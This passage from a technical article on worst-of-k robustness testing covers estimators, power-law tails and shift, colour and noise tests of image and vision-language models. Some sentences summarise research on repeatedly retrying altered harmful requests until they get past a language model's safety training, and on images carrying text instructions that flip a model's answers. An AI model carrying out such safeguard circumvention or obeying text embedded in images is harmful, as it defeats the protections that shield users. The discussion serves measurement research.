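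But a long, thin region can pass between the grid points. The grid has only 25 combinations of shifts, widely spaced on ImageNet, while 775 random draws include 775 different combinations. That may be why the predicted accuracies are lower than the grid accuracies for both ImageNet models, but higher for three of the four models on smaller images. These opposing effects may partly cancel, so the close agreement in the table makes the Beta fit look somewhat better than it is.

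### How much the Beta assumption contributes

Two accuracies alone say very little about k = 775. For the augmented CIFAR-10 model, they are 90.92% for one draw and 79.92% for ten. Here are two invented populations of images that come within a fraction of a point of both:

- About 80% of the images never fail, and the other 20% fail on 45% of transformations. Accuracy has already levelled off at ten draws and is still about 80% at 775.
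- About 8% of the images always fail, and the other 92% fail on 1.4% of transformations. Accuracy at 775 draws is practically zero.

The Beta fit gives 62% because it assumes a smooth spread of failure probabilities. The grid result of 58.90% supports that assumption over both alternatives, but the first ten draws could not.

With n draws per image, a tester can estimate A(k) up to k = n without assuming a shape for the distribution of p, but needs an assumption to go further. A(k) depends only on the first k moments of that distribution, meaning the averages of p, p², and so on up to the k-th power. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that n draws per item are enough to estimate the first n moments.

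The Beta assumption has also done well on language models. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, used records of language models attempting mathematics and science questions 80 times each. They fitted a mixture of up to four Beta distributions to a few attempts and compared the predictions with estimates from all 80. They selected a single Beta distribution in 95% of the fits. With ten attempts per question, the average error for pass^60 was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12 points from raising each question's observed success rate to the 60th power. However, these predictions extended only from ten attempts to 60, which is a much smaller increase than from ten to 775.

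### The power-law tail

For large k, A(k) depends on the distribution of the per-draw failure probability p near 0. After k draws, nearly all images with p well above 1/k have failed at least once, but few with p well below 1/k have. A(k) is therefore roughly the share of images with p below 1/k.

Suppose the density near zero is C × p^(α−1) for some constant C. When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and the average becomes

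A(k) ≈ ∫ C p^(α−1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(α) / k^α

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This is a power law, and on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes it is a straight line with slope −α. For a Beta distribution the constant is Γ(α+β)/Γ(β), so the standard CIFAR-10 curve approaches 0.87/k^0.62. Each doubling of k then cuts accuracy by about a third. For the augmented model, with α ≈ 0.06, each doubling removes only about 4% of whatever accuracy is left.

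*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain a surprising power law in language models' success rates. Earlier researchers had let models attempt mathematics problems many times, or had repeatedly tried to get past a model's safety training with altered versions of a harmful request. In both cases, the negative logarithm of the average success rate followed a power law in the number of attempts. This was surprising because, for any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows.

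Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential decline on individual problems, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success probabilities behaves like p^(b−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. For large k, the negative logarithm of the success rate is almost the same as the share of problems still unsolved. A few very hard problems stay unsolved after many attempts, which slows the decline of the average. In a worst-of-k test, very robust images slow the decline in average accuracy in the same way.

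Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a curve that fell faster than any power law. Every harmful request got past the model's safety training within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of requests had success probabilities close to zero. An image classifier would behave the same way if, like Model A, it failed on at least 5% of the transformations of every image.

A straight line through the first few points on a logarithmic plot is a poor way to predict accuracy at large k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that power laws usually hold only at large k, and that a term which dominates at small k may later become irrelevant. Suppose accuracy were exactly 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It would fall from 100% at k = 1 to 17% at k = 10, and a straight line through those points would predict 0.5% at k = 1,000. The true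 value would be 5%, nearly all of it from the second term. The points also have unequal errors, which are correlated because all the points come from the same draws. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem. Judged against estimates from 10,000 attempts per problem, this predicted accuracy better than a straight line did.

### Where the curve settles

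Some images may have no harmful transformation at all. If they make up a share π of the images, the formula splits into two parts:

A(k) = π + (1 − π) × average of (1 − p(x))^k over the other images

The second part shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the curve approaches π, which is effectively the worst-case accuracy for rotations and shifts.

A Beta distribution has no separate group of images at exactly p = 0, so a Beta fit always predicts that accuracy will eventually reach zero. That prediction comes from the choice of curve and is not evidence about the model. It makes little difference at feasible values of k. To halve the predicted accuracy of the augmented CIFAR-10 model from 62% to 31%, a tester would need over 100,000 times as many draws, or almost 90 million per image. A test of a few thousand draws could not distinguish such a slow decline from a curve that levels off at, say,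 50%.

The standard CIFAR-10 model may have a small group of images that it never misclassifies, since its accuracy on the grid was 2.80% and the fit predicts 1.4%. But a gap this small could just as well come from the difference between a grid and random draws, or from a distribution that isn't quite a Beta.

### Estimating the curve from recorded draws

A tester who makes n draws per image and records every result can estimate worst-of-k accuracy for every k up to n. If an image fails on f of its n draws, the estimate for that image is

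C(n − f, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k recorded draws that contain no failure. With n = 100, f = 5 and k = 10, it is

C(95, 10) / C(100, 10) = (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.584

The worst-of-k accuracy is the average of these estimates over all images. *τ-bench* gives the same estimator in terms of successes.

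The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof for the pass@k version. Any k of the n draws, chosen without looking at the results, are k independent draws, so the chance that they contain no failure is (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all such groups leaves the expected value unchanged and reduces the noise. The same paper proves that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k.

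Estimating p as f/n and using (1 − f/n)^k instead gives a result that is biased upward for k above 1, again by Jensen's inequality, and the bias is larger when there are fewer draws. In the example, this shortcut gives 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599, which is a little too high. With 20 draws and one failure, it still gives 0.599 for k = 10, but the unbiased estimate is 0.5. Twenty draws is a realistic number, since *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on 507 business tasks, uses 20 attempts per task. The paper also gives both formulas.

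When n = k, the estimate for each image is 1 if there were no failures and 0 otherwise, which is the ordinary worst-of-k test. Extra draws make the result less noisy even if the tester only wants the figure for k = 10. Tironi and colleagues found this estimator more accurate than their Beta mixture in every comparison where n was at least k, and they recommend the mixture only when k is larger than n and for calculating intervals.

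A tester need not divide the draws equally among the images. Kazdan and colleagues suggest giving more attempts to the problems on which a model has had the fewest successes, because those problems determine the tail. In a robustness test, this means more draws for the images that have not yet failed. An image that has failed on five of its first ten draws will contribute almost nothing to accuracy at k = 775, so a more exact estimate of its failure probability is of little use. This allocation gave large gains on some artificial data, but on real data they found it hard to separate its benefit from that of the Beta fit. A tester who uses earlier results to choose where to draw next should use the Beta fit, because the unbiased estimator assumes that n was fixed in advance.

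### How many draws find a rare failure

The chance that k draws all miss a failure region of probability p is (1 − p)^k. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. A region that covers 1% of the range takes 299 draws and one that covers 0.1% takes 2,995. Ten draws reach 95% only for failures that cover at least 26% of the range.

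Failures can easily be rarer than that. Suppose an image fails only when the rotation falls within a 2° band and the shift falls within a one-pixel-square patch. If rotations range over ±30° and shifts over ±3 pixels along each axis, this region covers (2/60) × (1/36), or about 0.09%, of the range, and finding it with 95% confidence takes about 3,240 draws. The rule works for any number of parameters because it depends only on the region's probability, but adding parameters can make that probability much smaller, as it does for random noise added to thousands of pixels.

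If n draws on an image find no failure, a 95% upper limit for its failure probability is about 3/n. After 775 draws without a failure, the limit is 0.4%. This limit applies to a single image chosen before testing, not to every image that passes. If 10,000 images each had a failure probability of 3/n, about 500 would still pass all n draws.

### What to report

A worst-of-k accuracy is hard to interpret without the value of k. The distribution of the draws matters as much as the limits of the range. If a tester draws angles from a bell curve centred on zero instead of a uniform distribution, most rotations are small, p(x) falls for most images, and accuracy rises at every k.

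The random seeds fix the sequence of draws, so others can use them to repeat the test exactly. It should also be clear whether each image received its own draws. Using the same ten transformations for every image doesn't change the expected accuracy. However, one unusually harmful transformation then lowers the result for many images at once, and the usual formulas for the error no longer hold.

With separate draws, the tester can easily calculate a 95% interval from the estimates for each image. The interval is their mean plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images. For an estimate of 20.13% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the margin is about ±0.8 percentage points. On 1,000 images it would be ±2.5 points. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) works out the corresponding uncertainty for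 pass@k on agent tasks.

Repeating the test with several seeds shows only how much the result varies with the draws, because the images stay the same. By the Beta fit above, repeated runs of the CIFAR-10 test would mostly stay within about ±0.5 points of their average, but the result would vary more on new images. If the tester also publishes n and the number of failures f for every image, readers can calculate the accuracy and its interval for any k up to n.

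## Small crops and pixel shifts on large pretrained models

The networks in the early rotation tests were small and were trained on fairly narrow sets of photographs. Larger models, more training data or better architectures might have removed their weakness. Researchers have since tested newer models under much gentler changes than a 30° rotation, often a one-pixel shift.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often a one-pixel shift changes a network's prediction on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Shifting a random crop diagonally by one pixel changed the prediction for between 5% and 14% of images on three common network designs. When they shrank the photograph and placed it on a black background, a one-pixel shift changed up to about 30% of predictions. Each test used a fixed shift, without searching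 for a harmful one, so these results are for k = 1.

The networks were trained on random crops, which should have taught them to ignore small shifts. Azulay and Weiss argue that this training works only for images very similar to the training images, and that a biased training set leaves many cases out. If so, a much larger and more varied training set should help.

### One random shift and the worst shift

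In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested two models pretrained on very large datasets, OpenCLIP (two billion captioned images) and DINOv2 (unlabeled images). They resized each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels, cut out a 224 × 224 crop, and then shifted the crop's position. Shifting it one pixel to the right removes the leftmost column of pixels and adds a new one on the right, much like turning a camera very slightly. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays inside every possible crop, so cropping out the object can't be the cause of a changed prediction.

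They report consistency under one random shift and "adversarial robustness", the share of images for which no shift in the set changes the output.

Shifman and Weiss don't list the shifts in each set, but in a proof they count every crop position up to Δ pixels away in each direction, including diagonals. That gives (2Δ + 1)² positions, counting the unmoved crop: 9 for shifts of up to one pixel, 49 for three, 121 for five and 361 for nine. The table gives the share of images that keep their predicted label.

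| Model | One random shift, up to 1 pixel | All 9 crops | One random shift, up to 9 pixels | All 361 crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.50% | 86.45% | 91.60% | 69.78% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.92% | 94.35% | 96.33% | 85.65% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.44% | 85.37% | 90.54% | 65.25% |
| DINOv2 | 97.60% | 93.45% | 95.87% | 84.16% |

Raising the maximum shift from one pixel to nine lowers OpenCLIP's consistency by only 4 points but its robustness to the worst shift by 20. Larger shifts are therefore only slightly more harmful on average. Most of the extra loss comes from taking the worst of 361 crops instead of nine, which is the same effect as raising k.

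The changes are also concentrated in some of the images. With shifts of up to nine pixels, OpenCLIP's label changes on 9.5% of shifted crops, but about 35% of images have at least one crop that changes it. In those images, the label therefore changes on about 27% of crops on average, or roughly 98 of the 361. Ten random crops of an image with exactly that rate would include at least one label change 96% of the time. If only a few of an image's crops change the label, ten random crops would usually miss them.

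More training data has not solved the problem. OpenCLIP is slightly less stable than ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet in the usual way, in every column of the table. DINOv2 is much more stable than ResNet-50 but slightly less stable than ConvNeXt-L, which was also trained on ImageNet alone. Model size may matter more. ConvNeXt-T, a smaller version of the same design, kept its label on all 361 crops for 75.18% of images, compared with 85.65% for the large version. However, the large version is also more accurate, and Shifman and Weiss note that accuracy contributes to stable labels.

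Neither measure accounts for whether the output was correct, so these results aren't accuracies. DINOv2's accuracy was 84.11% on unshifted images. If it was the same on the images in the shift test, its accuracy under the worst of the 361 crops was between 68% and 84%. It would be 68% if DINOv2 was originally right about every image whose label changed, and 84% if it was originally wrong about all of them.

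A shift can also change a network's representation of an image without changing the label. The representation is a list of numbers that the network computes before it assigns a label, and other systems can use it for other tasks. Shifman and Weiss used it to find the most similar picture among 1,300 images of the same class, and checked whether shifting the image changed the match. With DINOv2, the match stayed the same 84.77% of the time under one random shift of up to one pixel, but only 62.42% of images kept the same match under every such shift. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures were 74.79% and 26.91%.

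This test is harsh because several pictures may match almost equally well. In one example, a picture of a baby holding a lens cap, the match alternated between four pictures as the crop moved, and all four resembled the original. A changed match is therefore often harmless, but it shows that the representation is less stable than one would infer from the labels.

### Choosing the crop consistently

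Shifman and Weiss's remedy requires no retraining. A simple rule scores every 140 × 140 crop inside the 224 × 224 image, and the network receives only the crop with the highest score. If the whole image moves by a pixel, the highest-scoring crop usually moves with it, so the network receives the same pixels as before. The rule doesn't have to find the object. One version multiplies the pixels by a fixed set of random numbers, and the other uses a filter that responds to blob-like regions.

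The method can fail when the winning crop lies near the edge of the image, since a shift may then push it out or bring in a better one. For an image n pixels wide, a crop m pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the chance that every shifted version yields the same crop is at least

((n − m + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − m + 1 + 2Δ))²

provided that the winner is equally likely to be anywhere. With n = 224 and m = 140, each version of the image contains 85 × 85 possible crops. The nine versions within one pixel contain 87 × 87 different crops between them and have 83 × 83 in common. If the winner is one of the common crops, every version selects it, which happens with probability (83/87)², or 91%. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the guarantee falls to (67/103)², or 42%.

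Actual stability was higher than this, because a network often gives the same answer for two different crops. With the blob filter, the share of images for which DINOv2 kept the same match under every one-pixel shift rose from 62.42% to 95.14%. The share that kept the same label rose from 93.45% to 98.78% at one pixel and from 84.16% to 89.45% at nine. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.43%. ConvNeXt-L lost more accuracy, 4.5 points, and gained less label stability, under 2 points at nine pixels.

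A larger crop gives the network more of the picture but weakens the guarantee. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss of accuracy if the rule selects a 224-pixel crop from the full 256-pixel image, as in ordinary use. But by the same formula, the guarantee for one-pixel shifts would be only 78%. The method also handles only whole-pixel shifts.

### Aliasing

The other approach is to change the architecture so that shifts matter less. If a row of pixels alternates between light and dark, keeping every second pixel can leave a row that is entirely light. Shifting the original row by one pixel first would leave it entirely dark. This is an example of aliasing, in which detail too fine for the coarser spacing turns into a false pattern that depends on where the sampling starts. Under the sampling theorem, avoiding aliasing requires at least two samples per cycle of the finest pattern present.

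Convolutional networks reduce resolution in this way several times. Azulay and Weiss examined one network in which these steps together keep one position in 60 along each axis, so they expect it to be exactly invariant to only one shift in 3,600. A vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels samples at every sixteenth pixel in a single step. The nonlinear operations inside a network worsen the problem by creating new fine detail that can also alias.

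In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt the transformer XCiT to avoid this. Their version filters out overly fine detail each time before it reduces the resolution. Around each nonlinear operation, it temporarily raises the resolution, then filters the result before lowering it again. It also drops the codes that mark each patch's position. XCiT's attention, the operation that combines information across the image, was already suitable because it compares features using sums over all positions, which don't change when the whole image moves. Ordinary attention compares patches with each other instead.

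The comparison included the new model, the original, and a version that uses adaptive polyphase sampling (APS). APS chooses which positions to keep based on the image content, so the choice shifts with the image. Each worst-case test used a grid of 13 × 13 = 169 shifts, either up to 6 pixels in whole-pixel steps or up to 3 pixels in half-pixel steps. These tests measure grid accuracy, not just whether the prediction changes.

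| Model | Clean accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Worst of 169 whole-pixel shifts | Worst of 169 half-pixel-step shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 91.4% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| XCiT-Small with APS | 81.3% | 100.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The original model loses 11 points under the worst whole-pixel shift, while the alias-free model loses half a point. In smaller versions of the same models, the original falls from 70.4% to 50.9% and the alias-free one from 70.5% to 69.9%.

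APS gives the same output after any whole-pixel shift, so the 169 settings in the half-pixel test reduce to four distinct cases: a half-pixel offset horizontally, vertically, in both directions or in neither. For this model the test is effectively a worst of four, which is easier than a worst of 169, but the model still loses 3 points. Michaeli and Soudry expect a larger loss under arbitrary fractions of a pixel.

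The alias-free model needs no extra parameters, but training took 487 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 hours for the original. Raising and lowering the resolution accounts for most of the added time.

### Wrap-around shifts and camera shifts

The shifts in the XCiT table wrap around, so pixels that leave the image on one side reappear on the other. Wrapping loses no information, which makes guarantees much easier to prove. Crop selection, adapted to wrap-around shifts, gives the same output for every whole-pixel shift, and DINOv2 still reaches 83.93% accuracy with it. Real cameras don't produce wrap-around shifts, because when a camera turns, part of the scene leaves the picture and something new enters.

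Shifman and Weiss tested whether protection against wrap-around shifts carries over to realistic shifts, using AFC, an earlier alias-free convolutional network that Michaeli helped to design. AFC's output is guaranteed to stay the same under wrap-around shifts, but not when the crop moves. For about 10% of images, at least one one-pixel shift of the crop changed the nearest match. Removing aliasing still helps against realistic shifts. AFC gave the same label on all 361 crops for 87.67% of images, compared with 75.18% for ConvNeXt-T, the design on which it is based, although AFC was less accurate (74.91% against 78.29%).

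Michaeli and Soudry also tested crop movements of up to 6 pixels and interpolated shifts of up to one pixel, in steps of a sixth of a pixel. Under both, their alias-free transformer was more accurate than the original XCiT, the APS version and three other transformers. The ordinary vision transformer lost the most accuracy under crop movements, but under sub-pixel shifts it beat XCiT and two other models that combine transformers with features of convolutional networks. A ranking based on one kind of shift may not hold for another.

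### The worst of twenty video frames

Videos contain small natural variations, so nobody has to simulate them. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames before it and ten after it. They counted a model as correct only if it classified all of these neighbouring frames correctly. They name the worst-of-k test as the inspiration for this rule.

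Neighbouring frames can differ a lot if the camera or the object moves fast. Four people therefore compared the neighbours with the central frame and discarded about a fifth of the pairs as dissimilar or wrongly labelled. The review modestly reduced the measured drop in accuracy, from 16.2 to 14.6 points for the best model on the test set built from ImageNet-Vid, a collection of labelled videos.

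On that test set, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs fell from 67.5% on the central frames to 52.5% on the worst neighbours. Further training on video frames raised these figures to 80.8% and 65.7% but left the gap at 15 points. On a second set, made from YouTube videos, the same kind of training narrowed the gap from 13.2 points to 9.4. Object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, also did worse on the worst neighbours. One detector's standard score fell from 62.8 to 48.8, and the drop was almost as large when only the location counted.

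*Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019) used the same YouTube collection but scored pairs of frames instead of the worst frame in a group. According to Shankar and colleagues, the best classifiers in that study lost only about 3% of accuracy. They attribute the smaller drop mainly to the scoring rule. Nobody had reviewed the frames in the earlier study, which should have made its drop larger.

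Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a model that fails on one will often fail on the next. Because the twenty frames are not independent draws, the formula for accuracy at larger k doesn't apply. The tester also can't simply add more frames, since frames further away in time look less like the original. The advantage of the test is that it is realistic, since each failure is on a frame that a camera recorded.

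### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images show the same gap between the effect of an average change and that of the worst of several. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model, was asked whether a photograph of butterflies contained two monarchs. It answered yes for the original photograph and no after a shift of two pixels to the left.

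The test used NaturalBench, a benchmark of simple questions about photographs. It applied 27 changes to each image, including eight sideways wrap-around shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of 30° in either direction. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were tested on only the first 560 images.

| Model | Answers changed, average shift | Changed by at least one of 8 shifts | Answers changed, average rotation | Changed by at least one of 2 rotations |
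|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 14% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-4o's output changed at least once in eight shifts for 19% of images. An 8% average would put that figure at about 49% if every image were equally unstable and the shifts acted independently, so here too the changes cluster in a minority of images.

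At least one of the 27 changes altered GPT-4o's answer for 93% of images. We can learn almost nothing about geometric changes from that figure, because six of the 27 put text on the image, such as an instruction to answer "No", and those six alone altered the answer for 92% of images.

A changed answer can be correct, since rotation can alter the right answer to a question about direction. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that many questions unrelated to direction were affected too. The model also tends to be less accurate on questions whose answers change. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 88% of the questions for which no image change altered its answer, compared with 79% of all questions.

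In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on another benchmark. Each shift changed 6.2% of answers on average, and the answer changed at least once for 16.8% of images. Shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so average accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy under the worst of several shifts would still fall, because a corrected answer on one image doesn't offset a new error on another.

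The evidence on model size is mixed. Wani and colleagues conclude that larger models are more accurate but no more robust, partly because their internal representations move at least as much when the image changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the larger Qwen2.5-VL model more stable than the smaller one. Across all 27 changes, the larger model's answer changed at least once for 36% of images, compared with 52% for the smaller model. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now several generations old, and neither study tested their successors.

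## Corruptions and chains of image edits

Someone who uploads a photograph may brighten it, then raise its contrast, then add a warm tint. Each edit may be harmless on its own, but the model has to handle their combined effect. Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, searched for the combinations of edits that lowered a model's accuracy most.

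The full set contains ten kinds of edit. Six have 20 intensity levels each: brightness, contrast, automatic contrast, colour strength, sharpness, and "solarize", which inverts all pixel values above a threshold. Three add a constant to the red, green or blue channel, with 30 levels each. Conversion to greyscale has only one level, bringing the total to 211 single edits. A chain is a sequence of N edits, with repeats allowed, so there are 211^N possible chains, or about 9.4 million for N = 3 and 420 billion for N = 5. Most of the experiments left out greyscale or solarize, so they had fewer possible chains.

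### Random search for a harmful chain

1. Draw a chain uniformly at random.
2. Apply it to every image in a test sample.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on the edited sample.
4. Keep the chain if this accuracy is the lowest so far.
5. Repeat K times, and report the lowest accuracy.

Volpi and Murino look for a single chain of edits that is bad for the whole sample, while the worst-of-k test picks the worst draw separately for each image. With the same draws, the per-image score can't be higher than the shared-chain score, because each image's own worst chain is at least as harmful to it as the shared one.

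Accuracy on the worst shared chain can be far higher than worst-of-k accuracy. Suppose that a model, like the imaginary Model A, misclassifies each image on 5% of chains, and that these chains differ from image to image. Accuracy then stays near 95% even on the worst chain, however many the tester tries, while worst-of-100 accuracy would be 0.6%. A search for one shared chain finds only weaknesses that many images have in common. That is still useful, since a change in the light affects every picture that a street camera takes.

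On MNIST, Volpi and Murino applied 10,000 random chains of three edits to 1,000 test digits. A large share of the chains had little effect on accuracy, but the worst one cut it from 99.3% to 16.0%, averaged over six trained networks.

### Evolutionary search

A genetic algorithm uses earlier results to choose the next chains. It starts with ten random chains and measures the model's accuracy under each. It then draws two groups of five parents, favouring chains that gave low accuracy, and pairs them up. It cuts both chains in a pair at the same random point and swaps their tails to make two new chains. Finally, it replaces each edit with a random one with probability 0.1, and the next generation begins.

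After about 310 evaluations on MNIST, this search had found chains more harmful than 99.9% of random ones. By the 3/p rule, a random search needs about 3,000 evaluations for a 95% chance of finding a chain that harmful. This search is probably faster because harmful chains tend to contain harmful edits, which their offspring inherit, whereas a random search draws each chain independently.

The table gives the lowest accuracy each search found, with the total number of evaluations in brackets. The figures for the evolutionary search are the best of three or six runs. CamVid is a set of street scenes in which the model labels every pixel. The face detector is a widely used software tool.

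| Task | Edits per chain | Unedited | Random search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 99.3% | 16.0% (10,000) | 12.2% (6,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 94.6% | 72.4% (1,000) | 56.5% (3,030) |
| CamVid | 5 | 86.2% | 45.8% (500) | 31.1% (1,530) |
| Face detection | 3 | 87.8% | 78.9% (15,000) | 70.5% (6,060) |
| Face detection | 5 | 87.8% | 51.6% (15,000) | 17.4% (6,060) |

The comparison on CIFAR-10 and CamVid is unfair to random search, because evolutionary search had three times as many evaluations. On MNIST and the faces, evolutionary search had fewer evaluations and still found lower accuracy. Its lead on the faces grew from 8 points to 34 when the chains grew from three edits to five, which fits the idea that random search does relatively worse as the space gets larger. The evolutionary results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 points across three networks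 on CIFAR-10, so one run is weak evidence of how low accuracy can go.

### Training on the chains

Volpi and Murino then compared random augmentation, which applies a fresh random chain to each training image, with training on chains found by a search. The second method starts with a list of allowed chains containing only "no change". The network trains for a while on chains drawn from the list, then a search finds the worst chain for the current network and adds it to the list. They repeated this 100 times on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The method resembles worst-of-k training, but worst-of-k training would pick the worst draw for each example at each step.

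Each cell below gives accuracy on unedited images, then accuracy under the worst chain that a new evolutionary search found for that network.

| Task | Ordinary training | Random augmentation | Chains from random search | Chains from evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% / 12.2% | 99.3% / 92.7% | 99.2% / 97.9% | 99.3% / 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% / 56.5% | 94.4% / 86.2% | 95.0% / 86.7% | 94.6% / 91.3% |
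| CamVid | 86.2% / 31.1% | 85.1% / 81.1% | 85.4% / 82.4% | 85.1% / 82.2% |

Random augmentation produced most of the improvement. Searching added about 5 points on MNIST, up to 5 on CIFAR-10 and about 1 on CamVid. Accuracy on unedited images hardly changed.

The searches helped more on unfamiliar data. When the MNIST networks were tested on house numbers from street photographs, accuracy was 36.5% after ordinary training, 39.5% after random augmentation and 48.9% after training on the chains from evolutionary search. The gain was much smaller on digits from another handwritten set, from 81.2% to 84.0%.

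On MNIST, 100 random searches, each with 100 evaluations of 1,000 images, require ten million extra runs of the model. In *Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2022) consider such searches impractical for large problems.

### A thousand random colour changes

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, ran a test much closer to worst-of-k, with a very large k. They described each pixel by its hue (its place on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its brightness. They then shifted the hue of the whole image by one random amount and the saturation by another, and left the brightness alone. The shapes stay intact, so a horse may turn green but still looks like a horse. (A dataset with lemons and limes would be another matter.)

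The search makes up to 1,000 tries per image and stops at the first error. Stopping early saves computation without changing the score, since one error is enough to count the image as wrong. The hue shift always comes from the full colour wheel, but the range for saturation starts at zero and widens with every try, so that the search finds mild changes first. The draws are therefore independent but not identically distributed. If p_i(x) is the failure probability at try i, an image survives with probability

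(1 − p₁(x)) × (1 − p₂(x)) × … × (1 − p₁₀₀₀(x))

instead of (1 − p(x))^1000.

On CIFAR-10, the search reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first try, which changed only the hue, fooled it on more than 14% of images. A network trained to resist small pixel changes did hardly better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. Adding randomly recoloured images to VGG16's training raised its accuracy under the search to 69.1% but lowered its accuracy on unmodified images by nearly 4 points.

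The effect of the colour search depends on the data. Volpi and Murino's chains of image edits reduced an MNIST network's accuracy to 16%, but the same colour search left it at 97.9%.

### Pixel noise and the trouble with many dimensions

Random search works well for finding the worst-case colour shift because there are only two parameters to search, one fewer than for rotation and translation combined. It is close to useless for finding the worst-case pixel noise, which changes thousands of values independently. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

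Start with a linear model, whose errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. Let d be the distance from an image to that boundary, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Gaussian noise adds an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ to each of the n pixel values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is itself a normal draw with standard deviation σ, whatever n is, so the failure probability is

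p = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. The total length of the noise, however, is about σ√n, which grows with the number of pixels. Nearly all of that length is sideways movement that brings the image no closer to an error.

Ford and colleagues give an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, which puts the boundary at distance 0.23 from the original image. In three dimensions, a typical noise draw has length 0.17, so the noisy copies and the nearest error are about equally far from the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and a typical draw has length 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies. If the boundary were at distance 0.5, still 11 times closer than the noisy copies, only one draw in 3.5 million would cross it.

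The contrast is starker if the tester draws random changes of a fixed length r and the boundary is r/10 away. In three dimensions, 45% of draws land beyond the boundary, and ten draws find an error 99.7% of the time. In 3,072 dimensions, only about one draw in 70 million lands beyond it, so a 95% chance of finding an error takes over 200 million draws, whereas a gradient search would move directly to the boundary.

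Ford and colleagues tested whether the linear prediction holds for real networks, which are not linear. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified it 1% of the time, then used a gradient-based attack to look for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most distances were close to the linear prediction. Adding noise with a typical length of 31.4 to one picture of a panda made an ImageNet network label it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, so ten draws have a 1% chance of finding that mistake. The attack found a poodle error at distance 0.189 and an error of another class at 0.024.

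A theorem also shows, without any assumption about the model, that if a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. (Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and its value here is negative.) For a given μ, errors are farthest from the typical noisy copy when the boundary is flat.

A few noise draws rarely find the nearest error, but their error rate gives a fair idea of how far away it is. This estimate can fail, as it did for an MNIST network trained against small pixel changes. The network resisted those changes better but did no better in noise, because its decision boundary was far from flat. The error rate worked well as a warning sign of ineffective defences. Several published defences had made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the errors, and they showed no improvement in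 noise.

### Corruption benchmarks report averages

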